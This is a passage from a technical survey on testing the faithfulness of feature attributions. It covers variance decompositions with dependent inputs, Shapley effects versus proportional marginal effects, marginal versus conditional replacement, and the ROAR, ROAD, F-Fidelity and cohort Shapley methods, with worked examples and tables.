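Picard and colleagues could not reproduce that stability. They used 12 attribution methods, 10 references and 14,000 explanations, and found the combined measure as unstable as its two parts. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had tested only references that remove little information. Blücher and colleagues' 40 set-ups also varied the patches and the model, and used only five types of replacement. But the two studies also compared different attribution methods, so the references may not fully explain the different results.

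The linear example shows that the combined measure can't guarantee consistent rankings. With two features, it equals the effect of the feature ranked first minus the effect of the other. For the input (1, 4) and a reference of (0, 0), ranking feature 2 first scores 4 − 2 = 2, and ranking feature 1 first scores −2. With a reference of (0, 3), ranking feature 1 first scores 1 and ranking feature 2 first scores −1. Subtracting the two areas doesn't prevent this reversal, because the reference value determines which feature has the larger effect. The consistency that Blücher and colleagues found was therefore shown only for the methods and replacements they tried. Møller and colleagues also warn that these curves can be sensitive to the tester's settings.

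### When explanations keep different amounts of text

A comparison can also go wrong when every method uses the same reference value but some methods replace much more of the input than others. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan found this problem in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two metrics for language models that treat each word's attribution score as a probability. In Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of staying in the text, and otherwise the tester replaces its internal representation with zeros. The metric then measures how much closer the resulting output is to the model's output for the full text than the output for a blank input is. In Soft-NC, the same word has an 80 percent chance of being removed, and the metric measures how much the output changes.

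An attribution with higher average scores keeps more words, so its Soft-NS can rise even if it ranks the words badly. Huang and Chan checked this on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
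| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which kept the second-highest number of words. Comparing methods that keep different numbers of words is like comparing X₁ over a range of 1 with X₂ over a range of 4 and attributing the whole difference to the inputs.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that the average reaches a target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.315. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so the test keeps half of the words on average. The ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5 to 95 percent and take the area under the resulting curve.

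After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS of the nine methods on both of the main language models Huang and Chan tested. The Soft-NC results were less clear, since random scores still beat three methods on one model and two on the other when averaged over five datasets. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needed the additional context or the attributions had put the most important words in the wrong order.

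The correction equalises the expected number of words the tester keeps, but each attribution still determines which words those are likely to be. Two methods with the same target are therefore tested on different distributions of masks, whereas infidelity can be computed on the same masks for every method. The same number of words can also carry different amounts of information. One review might depend on a single adjective, while another might need a whole sentence to show that its praise is sarcastic.

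## What variance shares mean when features are dependent

The variance decomposition requires independent inputs, but features in real data are usually correlated. Older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Tossing a separate coin for each switch of a masked model doesn't remove this correlation, because the kept features still carry information about the replaced ones. Sensitivity analysts have the same difficulty with physical models and have proposed several ways to divide the variance among correlated inputs.

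### How the decomposition fails

Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation r is 0.5. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2r = 3. The last term comes from the covariance of the inputs, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work out what the usual averages give for a linear function like this one. Knowing X₁ also tells the analyst something about X₂, so the mean output for a given X₁ is X₁ + 0.5X₁. The components are

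f₁ = 1.5X₁, f₂ = 1.5X₂, f₁₂ = −0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂

The components have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25 instead of the output variance of 3 because the components are correlated. One of them is now an interaction component, even though the function is additive.

The indices have the same problem. Each input's first-order index is 2.25/3 = 0.75. With X₂ fixed, X₁ still has a variance of 1 − r² = 0.75, so its total index is 0.75/3 = 0.25. Subtracting the first-order index from the total index measures interaction when the inputs are independent, but here it gives −0.5, which can't be a share of variance. Both first-order indices include the variance that the inputs share, while neither total index does. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes the same double counting and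 omission in older importance measures for linear regression.

Dependence also breaks the two-matrix estimator. The estimator copies one input's value from one random setting into another, which assumes that any combination of values can occur. Owen and Prieur give an example where the only possible pairs of values for two inputs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which never occurs.

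### Keeping the covariances

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, saved the decomposition by asking less of it. They require each component to be uncorrelated only with the components for smaller sets inside its own set. The pair component f₁₂ must be uncorrelated with f₁ and f₂, but f₁ and f₂ can be correlated with each other. Under this rule, X₁ + X₂ splits into X₁ and X₂ with no interaction. The index for a set u of inputs is

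Sᵤ = [ Var(fᵤ) + Σ Cov(fᵤ, fᵥ) ] / Var(Y)

where the sum runs over every set v that neither contains u nor lies inside it. These indices add up to 1. In the example, each input gets (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

An index that includes covariances can be negative. If Y = X₁ + 0.5X₂, where the inputs have unit variance and correlation r = −0.8, the output variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. The index of X₁ is (1 − 0.4)/0.45 = 1.33, and the index of X₂ is (0.25 − 0.4)/0.45 = −0.33. Neither is a share of the variance, because a share must lie between 0 and 1. Owen and Prieur point out that an input with no effect on the function would score zero and so rank above X₂, which does have an effect.

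They also object to a condition that Chastaing and colleagues' proof requires. The joint probability density must everywhere be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups of inputs were independent. This excludes inputs for which some combinations of values are impossible, and even correlated normal inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover either of the examples above.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under milder conditions. Roughly, no group of inputs may determine another, and the dependence between groups must not be too close to perfect. Two normal inputs qualify unless their correlation is exactly 1 or −1. The method reports a component's variance and its covariances separately. For X₂ in the last example, these are 0.25 and −0.40, which shows that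 the negative index comes from the correlation.

They also propose a way to separate interaction from dependence. To measure interaction, they calculate the ordinary variance indices of the same function after making the inputs independent while keeping each input's own distribution. A second set of indices measures dependence, and these are all zero only if the inputs are independent.

Il Idrissi and colleagues name estimating the decomposition as the first main challenge. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls computing it a difficult and open problem, although the TreeHFD algorithm can now estimate it from a data sample using ensembles of decision trees.

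### Shapley effects

A Shapley effect divides the variance without splitting the function into components. Art Owen linked the Shapley value to variance indices in 2014, and in 2016 Song and colleagues recommended it for dependent inputs and gave it its name. The value of a set S of inputs is the share of the output variance that knowing those inputs explains:

val(S) = Var( E[Y | X_S] ) / Var(Y)

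An input's Shapley effect is its Shapley value for val, meaning the average rise in val when the analyst learns that input, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be learned. No effect is negative, because learning another input can't reduce the explained variance. The effects always add up to 1.

When inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved. With two inputs, dependent or not, the Shapley effect is the average of the first-order and total indices. For X₁ + X₂, each input's Shapley effect is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. For X₁ + 0.5X₂ with r = −0.8, the Shapley effects are 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 1.33 and −0.33 for the indices that include covariances.

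The calculation can take many model runs. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, give the cost of Song and colleagues' algorithm as

N_v + m(d − 1)N_o N_i

where N_v is the number of runs for the total variance, m is the number of orders, and N_o and N_i are the sample sizes for averaging and for estimating each conditional variance. With ten inputs, 1,000 random orders, N_o = 1 and N_i = 3, that comes to 27,000 runs plus N_v. The algorithm also needs to draw some inputs conditionally on the others, which requires knowing how they depend on each other.

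### An input the model never uses

Suppose that Y = X₁, and that X₂ is correlated with X₁ but plays no part in the calculation. Knowing X₁ explains all the variance, and knowing X₂ alone explains r² of it. If the analyst learns X₁ first, X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0. If the analyst learns X₂ first, X₂ gets r² and X₁ gets the remaining 1 − r². The Shapley effects are therefore

1 − r²/2 for X₁ and r²/2 for X₂

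At r = 0.9, the unused input receives 40.5 percent of the variance. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this result "Shapley's joke" and propose an alternative that avoids it. Their proportional marginal effects also average over orders, but give some orders more weight than others. With two inputs, each one first receives its total index, and the two then divide whatever is left in proportion to those indices:

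PMEᵢ = Tᵢ + [ Tᵢ / (T₁ + T₂) ] × (1 − T₁ − T₂)

Here T₁ is 0.19 and T₂ is 0, so X₁ receives 0.19 and then all of the remaining 0.81.

| Measure at r = 0.9 | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 |

Herin and colleagues prove that, if no input is fully determined by the rest, inputs the model doesn't need get a share of zero and all others get a positive share. If X₂ were an exact copy of X₁, a function that uses only X₁ would have the same outputs as one that uses only X₂, so calling either input unused would be arbitrary. Owen and Prieur therefore defend giving the two inputs equal shares.

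People want different answers for different purposes. An engineer who can measure X₂ but not X₁ can remove 81 percent of the variance in the output by learning X₂, which a score of zero would hide. But a programmer who wants to simplify the model can delete X₂ without changing any output, while a score of 40 percent would suggest that deleting it changes the output.

The two measures can also disagree about inputs that the model uses. Herin and colleagues study Y = X₁ + βX₂ + X₃, where X₂ and X₃ are correlated only with each other. If β is 3 and the correlation is close to 1, the Shapley effects give X₂ and X₃ about 47 percent each, although the coefficient of X₂ is three times that of X₃. The proportional marginal effects give X₂ about 85 percent and X₃ about 9 percent.

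Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, compared the two measures on a model of the spring 2020 COVID-19 epidemic in France. They used 5,000 settings of nine inputs, which had become correlated when researchers fitted the model to real data. For the total number of reported cases, Shapley effects assigned 32 percent of the variance to the probability that an infected person has mild symptoms or none, while proportional marginal effects assigned it 88 percent. The share for the date when social distancing took effect was 13 percent by Shapley effects and 0.5 percent by proportional marginal effects. For the peak number of patients in intensive care, the two measures ranked the inputs almost identically. Foucault and colleagues conclude that the measures are complementary.

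In their second application, to radiation doses from CT scans, the scanner model received a Shapley effect of −2.6 percent for one type of scan, although Shapley effects can't be negative in theory. They attribute such negative values to their approximation, which estimates conditional variances from similar cases in the data. With errors of that size, an analyst can't expect an unused input to score exactly zero on either measure.

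### Interaction and dependence in one number

Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list two limits of Shapley effects: they may give a positive share to an input that has no effect on the output, and they can't distinguish interaction from dependence. The second limit is easy to see by comparing Y = X₁ at r = 0.9 with

Y = 0.436X₁ + 0.9X₁X₂

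where the inputs are now independent, again with a normal distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. The product accounts for 81 percent of the variance, and each input gets half of that. The Shapley effects are again 0.595 and 0.405. In one model X₂ does nothing, and in the other it's involved in most of the variation.

The first-order and total indices do distinguish these two cases. For X₂, they are 0.81 and 0 in the first model, and 0 and 0.81 in the second. Averaging the two indices discards this difference. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque discuss such indices, which measure an input's influence with and without its dependence on the others, and note that the algorithm for Shapley effects can also estimate them. However, the effects of strong interactions and strong dependence can partly cancel in the gap between an input's two indices, so a small gap doesn't rule out either one.

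### The same dispute about attributions

Researchers in explainable AI disagree about unused features for much the same reason. They disagree about whether replacement values should be drawn independently of the kept features (marginal replacement) or conditionally on them (conditional replacement). *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two on the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always equal. The output for the input being explained, (1, 1), is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' attributions must sum to 0.5.

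With marginal replacement, keeping only feature 2 leaves the average output at 0.5, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. With conditional replacement, keeping only feature 2 means feature 1 must also be 1, which raises the average output to 1. The Shapley values are then 0.25 and 0.25.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into the program. Observing one feature changes what we expect the others to be, but entering a different number for one feature leaves the other numbers as they were. The effect of setting some inputs by hand is therefore the average output with the remaining inputs drawn from their usual joint distribution, which is marginal replacement. The argument doesn't depend on any theory of what causes what in the world, because a program's inputs cause its output.

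This reverses the original justification for SHAP, whose inventors defined it with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates. Both versions are still in use. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that TreeSHAP, the variant for decision trees, uses marginal replacement, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

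*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also criticises conditional replacement, showing that it is highly sensitive to sparse data. In an extreme case, no two rows share a value for any feature, so conditioning on any one value picks out a single row. Each feature alone then reproduces the full output, and all features get equal scores, whatever the model does. A tester can avoid this by smoothing the data, but then the scores depend on the smoothing.

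Sundararajan and Najmi also object to marginal replacement. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If the first feature is 2 in 90 percent of cases and the second in 50 percent, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, even though the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that this makes sense, because a value further from its feature's average moves the output further from the output's average. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to use a single reference value for each feature, which avoids the asymmetry if the two values are the same.

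The main argument for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement creates inputs that don't occur. In the example with two identical features, marginal replacement runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Frye and colleagues make this objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), and add that marginal scores can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. Suppose a lender's program receives an applicant's age but ignores it and relies on credit age. The marginal score for age is zero, although older applicants get systematically different results. The conditional score is usually not zero, which is useful to an investigator looking for indirect discrimination. But zero is the correct score for a notice that has to list the factors the creditor actually used.

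*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) responds to the criticism that conditional scores reward unused features. The usual rule is that a feature should score zero if the model ignores it. The paper requires a zero score only if the feature also has no effect on the probability density of the data. The copied feature no longer breaks the rule, because the density depends on it. This makes conditional scores consistent with the rule, but only by treating them as descriptions of the model and its data together instead of the model alone.

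Kumar et al.'s *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds problems with both versions and argues that fixing them adds complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal reasoning to divide each feature's effect on the prediction into direct and indirect parts. If feature 2 causes feature 1 in the world, changing feature 2 would change feature 1 and therefore the output, so feature 2 deserves indirect credit. If the two features instead share a common cause, changing feature 2 would change neither feature 1 nor the output. The correlation can be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the data alone which answer is right.

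### Matching the test to the claim

Like a mismatched reference value, the wrong kind of replacement can make a faithfulness test penalize correct scores, as the example with two identical features shows. The tester removes feature 1, feature 2 or both, and records the average output each time. With marginal replacement, the output drops by 0.5, 0 and 0.5, respectively. With conditional replacement, it drops by 0, 0 and 0.5, because either feature reveals the other's value. The table gives the average squared gap between these drops and the ones the attribution predicts, so lower is better.

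| Attribution | Marginal test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.083 |
| Conditional Shapley values (0.25, 0.25) | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Each attribution scores higher on the test that uses the same kind of replacement as it does. A researcher could report either column as evidence that one method is more faithful, even though both attributions are exact.

The conditional attribution doesn't reach zero even when tested with conditional replacement. The masked model in that test is half of the earlier either-or model, so its additive share at even odds is two thirds, compared with 100 percent under marginal replacement. The function being tested returns one of its inputs, so the interaction comes entirely from the correlation in the data. A low additive share in a conditional test therefore doesn't show that the model itself combines features in a complicated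 way.

Image tests that fill gaps with a generative model approximate conditional replacement. In the earlier husky example, the nearly unchanged output correctly indicates that the deleted snow adds little to the rest of the scene, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier doesn't use the snow.

A faithfulness test can still give the wrong result when it replaces features in the same way as the attribution method. The conditional distribution is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* notes, so both the method and the test have to approximate it. A correct attribution can fail if the test uses a different, poor approximation. If the two share an approximation, any error in it affects both equally, and the inaccurate attribution can pass.

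## Repairs for tests that feed the model unfamiliar inputs

Replacing features removes information, but it also creates an input that may be unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 percent. Lost information therefore accounts for at most 13 points of the fall. The other 63 points were lost because the original network hadn't been trained on such images.

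A deletion test counts the whole fall in the model's score as evidence that the deleted pixels mattered, though part of the fall may occur because the altered image is unlike the model's training images. Comparing two attributions on the same photograph doesn't cancel this error, because the deletions leave holes of different shapes, and some shapes may distort the model's output more than others. Early testers didn't always try to avoid unnatural images. Hama and colleagues note that Samek's team filled regions with random noise partly to produce images unlike natural ones.

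Mixing two records from a data table can produce an impossible case. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the examples of a person who finished high school before being born and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. They also cite an attack that exploits such cases, in which an algorithm treats real people unfairly but still passes an audit by LIME or SHAP because the audit depends partly on the algorithm's outputs for invented people.

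Permutation importance still gives some evidence when shuffling creates unfamiliar inputs. Mase and colleagues call it a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling a feature barely changes the accuracy, the feature probably matters little, but a large drop may mean either that the model relied on the feature or just that it extrapolates badly to the unfamiliar inputs.

### Why simulators suffer less

The comparison between the two fields is weakest here, because sensitivity analysts have mostly worked with models for which unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem. Modellers build simulators largely to study conditions nobody has observed. The flood formula applies the same hydraulics to an extreme river as to an ordinary one. An unusual combination of inputs may strain the formula's assumptions, but the output still follows from them. Training constrains a neural network's outputs on the training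 data and much less elsewhere. Two networks that agree on every real photograph can disagree when half the pixels in those photographs are replaced with grey.

Simulators have impossible inputs too. The flood formula divides by the square root of the river's slope, so it gives no answer if the upstream level is below the downstream one. Owen and Prieur's example of two inputs with only three possible pairs of values could also describe a physical system. When analysts replace a slow simulator with a fitted approximation, the approximation, like other fitted models, can be wrong far from the runs used to build it.

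### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged images familiar by training on them. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
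4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The further it falls, the better the attribution.

They trained five networks for each setting. With 18 attribution methods, three image collections, five percentages, and a parallel test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, they had to create 540 altered datasets and train 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used the small CIFAR-10 images instead, because even eight methods at five percentages with three repeats take 120 training runs, too many for ImageNet.

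Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) are popular methods, but they did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attribution describes. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that the original network did not use those pixels, because the retrained network may have learned to get the same information from the remaining ones.

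Their own validation experiment shows how far the two networks can diverge. They generated data with 16 features, in which each case had the values

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Here z is the signal, whose sign determines the label, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is a little extra noise. The fixed vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features carry the signal, while d sets how much of η each feature receives. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, but with ROAR it didn't fall until they reached the four informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good score.

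But the original model did use the 12 features. If the extra noise is independent across features, the least-squares weights are proportional to

a − d × (a·d) / (d·d + 0.01)

where the dots stand for sums of products. For a feature with no signal, the first term is zero but the second generally isn't. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative ones. Removing them really does damage its predictions. The retrained model copes because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. ROAR is right that the 12 features are dispensable for predicting the label, but an attribution that gave them no credit would misdescribe the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features than of one particular model.

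Redundancy between neighbouring pixels also favours smooth explanations over scattered ones. When scattered pixels are removed, a new network can still learn from their neighbours. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used integrated gradients to choose which pixels to remove, and found that accuracy didn't drop until 70 percent of them were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

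### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining introduces another error. Suppose an attribution highlights the left side of the picture for cats and the right side for dogs. After the tester blanks out the highlighted side, a retrained network can tell cats from dogs by which side is blank, even if no trace of either animal remains. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the attribution a bad score even though it highlighted the right pixels.

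Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where the bar means "given". The left side limits how well any network can do on the altered images. The first term on the right is what the remaining content reveals once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the image. The third term is then zero, and the leak counts in full.

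Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did.

Their repair, Remove and Debias (ROAD), replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the removed pixels hard to locate, so the third term grows and offsets the second. The tester can then skip retraining. The method needs features whose neighbours resemble them, so it suits pixels but not the ten facts in a credit application.

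ROAD reduces the leak, but its scores still depend on the shape of the map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred attribution maps, or replaced each score with the highest one nearby, and in most comparisons the altered maps scored better on ROAD. Neither operation uses the classifier, so neither can add information about it. The paper interprets the improvement as a bias towards blurry maps. That is plausible, but averaging nearby scores can also make them more accurate by reducing noise, even though it discards detail. The experiment shows that ROAD doesn't measure how much information an attribution contains about the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the blurred maps were less faithful.

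### Training the model on masked inputs

A developer can make masks familiar to a model without tailoring them to any attribution. Eval-X, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it, trains one proxy model on images in which each pixel has a 50 percent chance of being masked. All attributions can share the proxy, and its training masks contain no information about the class. In their 2021 paper on the out-of-distribution problem, Hase, Xie and Bansal also proposed training models on inputs with missing features.

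*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions drawn from a retrained proxy might not hold for the original model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid this problem by changing the model that people will use. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned to guess hidden words, on texts with some words masked. Its performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test supported the claim that masked texts had become ordinary inputs for it. A tester can then mask words in this model's input with less reason to distrust the response. This helps only if the developer agrees to the fine-tuning beforehand, because a model already in use would have to be replaced.

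Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model and also limit how much the tester removes:

1. Fine-tune the copy on inputs from which a random share of the features, at most β, is missing.
2. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest, and remove a random part of them. Never remove more than the share β of the whole input.
3. Record whether the copy's prediction is still correct, repeat with other random choices, and average.
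4. Do the same for the features that the explanation leaves out.

Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, β is 10 percent, and the explanation names 500 pixels. Removing half of those would take out 250 pixels, but the limit reduces this to 102, so the copy never receives an image with more pixels missing than it did in training.

To compare metrics, Zheng and colleagues created a series of explanations ranked by quality. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into an attribution, from none to 100 percent, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The table shows the rank correlation between that order and each metric's order when the tester removes important pixels. It reverses the paper's signs, so 1 means the two orders match and −1 means they are opposite.

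| Images and starting attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random partial removal, which doesn't fine-tune the model, tied with F-Fidelity in three of the four rows. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing less at a time. Among the four rows, fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. It also helped on sensor data from boilers, where the correlation for removing unimportant features was 0.86 with F-Fidelity, 0.53 with partial removal alone and 0.22 with plain removal. On the images, all four metrics recovered the correct order when the tester removed unimportant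 pixels.

For text, plain removal already gave nearly perfect results. Zheng and colleagues suggest first checking how a model's accuracy responds to random masking, and using F-Fidelity only if accuracy falls quickly.

ROAR's −0.99 is strange because it means noisier Grad-CAM maps scored better, whereas smooth maps did well on ROAR in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment. The leak through the mask might explain the reversal, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this. A compact Grad-CAM region may reveal the class by its shape, and noise would break up that shape.

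The noise ladder is also an easy test, because a metric that detects when an attribution has become half random can still fail to rank two serious methods correctly. The starting attribution may not have been faithful either. F-Fidelity computes the explanation from the original model but tests it on the fine-tuned copy, so it shares ROAR's main weakness, though fine-tuning probably changes a model less than training from scratch does.

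### Filling gaps with a generative model

A tester can also make the replacement realistic without changing the classifier. An image generator can fill in the removed region, or a statistical model can supply plausible values for the missing facts in an application. *GANMEX* similarly uses a generator to produce reference images. To explain why a classifier chose one class over another, it turns the image into a similar one of the other class. Attributions based on these references scored better on ROAR than those based on blank images.

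Sarpong and Commey point out that the generator itself needs validating, and that an error in it looks the same as an error in the attribution. Mase and colleagues object to using one black box to explain another. Even a perfect generator can restore the removed evidence, as with the husky's snow. *Back to the Baseline* measured a similar trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar.

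None of these repairs has settled how to run the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports that the result still depends on, among other choices, the size of the altered regions, the replacement strategy, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

### Using only observed cases

Mase and colleagues avoid invented inputs altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, never runs the model on a new case. It needs only a table of real cases and the model's predictions for them:

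1. For each feature, decide which values count as similar to the value in the case being explained, called the target.
2. For any set of features, find the cohort, meaning all the observed cases that are similar to the target on every feature in the set.
3. Average the predictions over the cohort. This average takes the place of the masked model's output.
4. Compute Shapley values from these averages.

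Keeping a feature means requiring observations in the cohort to match the target on it, and removing the feature means dropping that requirement. The cohort always includes the target, so there is always at least one observation to average.

Their example has three features that are each 0 or 1. The eight combinations are cases 1 to 8, in counting order from 000 to 111, and case 7 (110) can't occur. The model is f = x₁ − 2x₂, and the target is case 1. Cases 1 to 6 have outputs of 0, 0, −2, −2, 1 and 1, and case 8 has an output of −1.

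| Features that must match | Cohort | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | −3/7 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | −1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 3 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 5 | 1/2 |
| All | 1 | 0 |

The attribution divides up the 3/7 by which the target exceeds the overall average. Feature 3 enters first in two of the six orders, and each time it raises the average from −3/7 to −1/3, a gain of 2/21. In the other four orders it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore (2 × 2/21)/6 = 2/63, or about 0.03. The same calculation gives −0.55 for feature 1 and 0.95 for feature 2. The model does not use feature 3, so that feature's small score comes entirely from the missing case, which makes the features dependent. If all eight cases were equally likely, the scores would be −0.5, 1 and 0.

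A second model, f = x₁x₂(1 − x₃), outputs 1 only for case 7 (110), which is impossible, so its output is 0 for every real case. An ordinary masked test with case 1 as the input and case 8 as the reference still produces case 7 when it keeps only feature 3, and the output jumps to 1. The exact Shapley values for this masked model are therefore −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, even though the output never changes across real cases. Cohort Shapley gives all three features zero.

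The method needs only predictions, so it works on models that outsiders can't run. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. They explained the prediction error, which is 1 for a reoffender whom the score missed and −1 for a false alarm. Race contributed −0.036 on average for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants, so Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often. Race was not an input to COMPAS, so a method that changes the model's inputs could not have produced these figures. Mase and colleagues caution that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS's merits.

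The user has to define similarity, which is easy for yes-or-no features but somewhat arbitrary for income or age. Mase and colleagues accept this requirement because people can inspect and dispute a stated rule more easily than a second model. The amount of computation needed for an exact result also grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Insertion and deletion scores from cohorts

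*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) turns the same idea into a faithfulness test. The insertion curve starts at the average prediction over all cases. At each step, the tester keeps only the cases that match the target on the next feature in the attribution's order and records their average prediction. The curve ends at the target's prediction, or at the average prediction if other cases also match the target on every feature. As before, the score is the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

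They tried the test on the CERN collisions, counting two values as similar if they differed by at most 10 percent of the measurement's range. The table compares these scores with those from ordinary replacement, including the earlier ones for integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP. Larger values are better in every column.

| Method | Cohort insertion | Cohort deletion | Replacement insertion | Replacement deletion |
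|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Gradient version of cohort Shapley | 9.7 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
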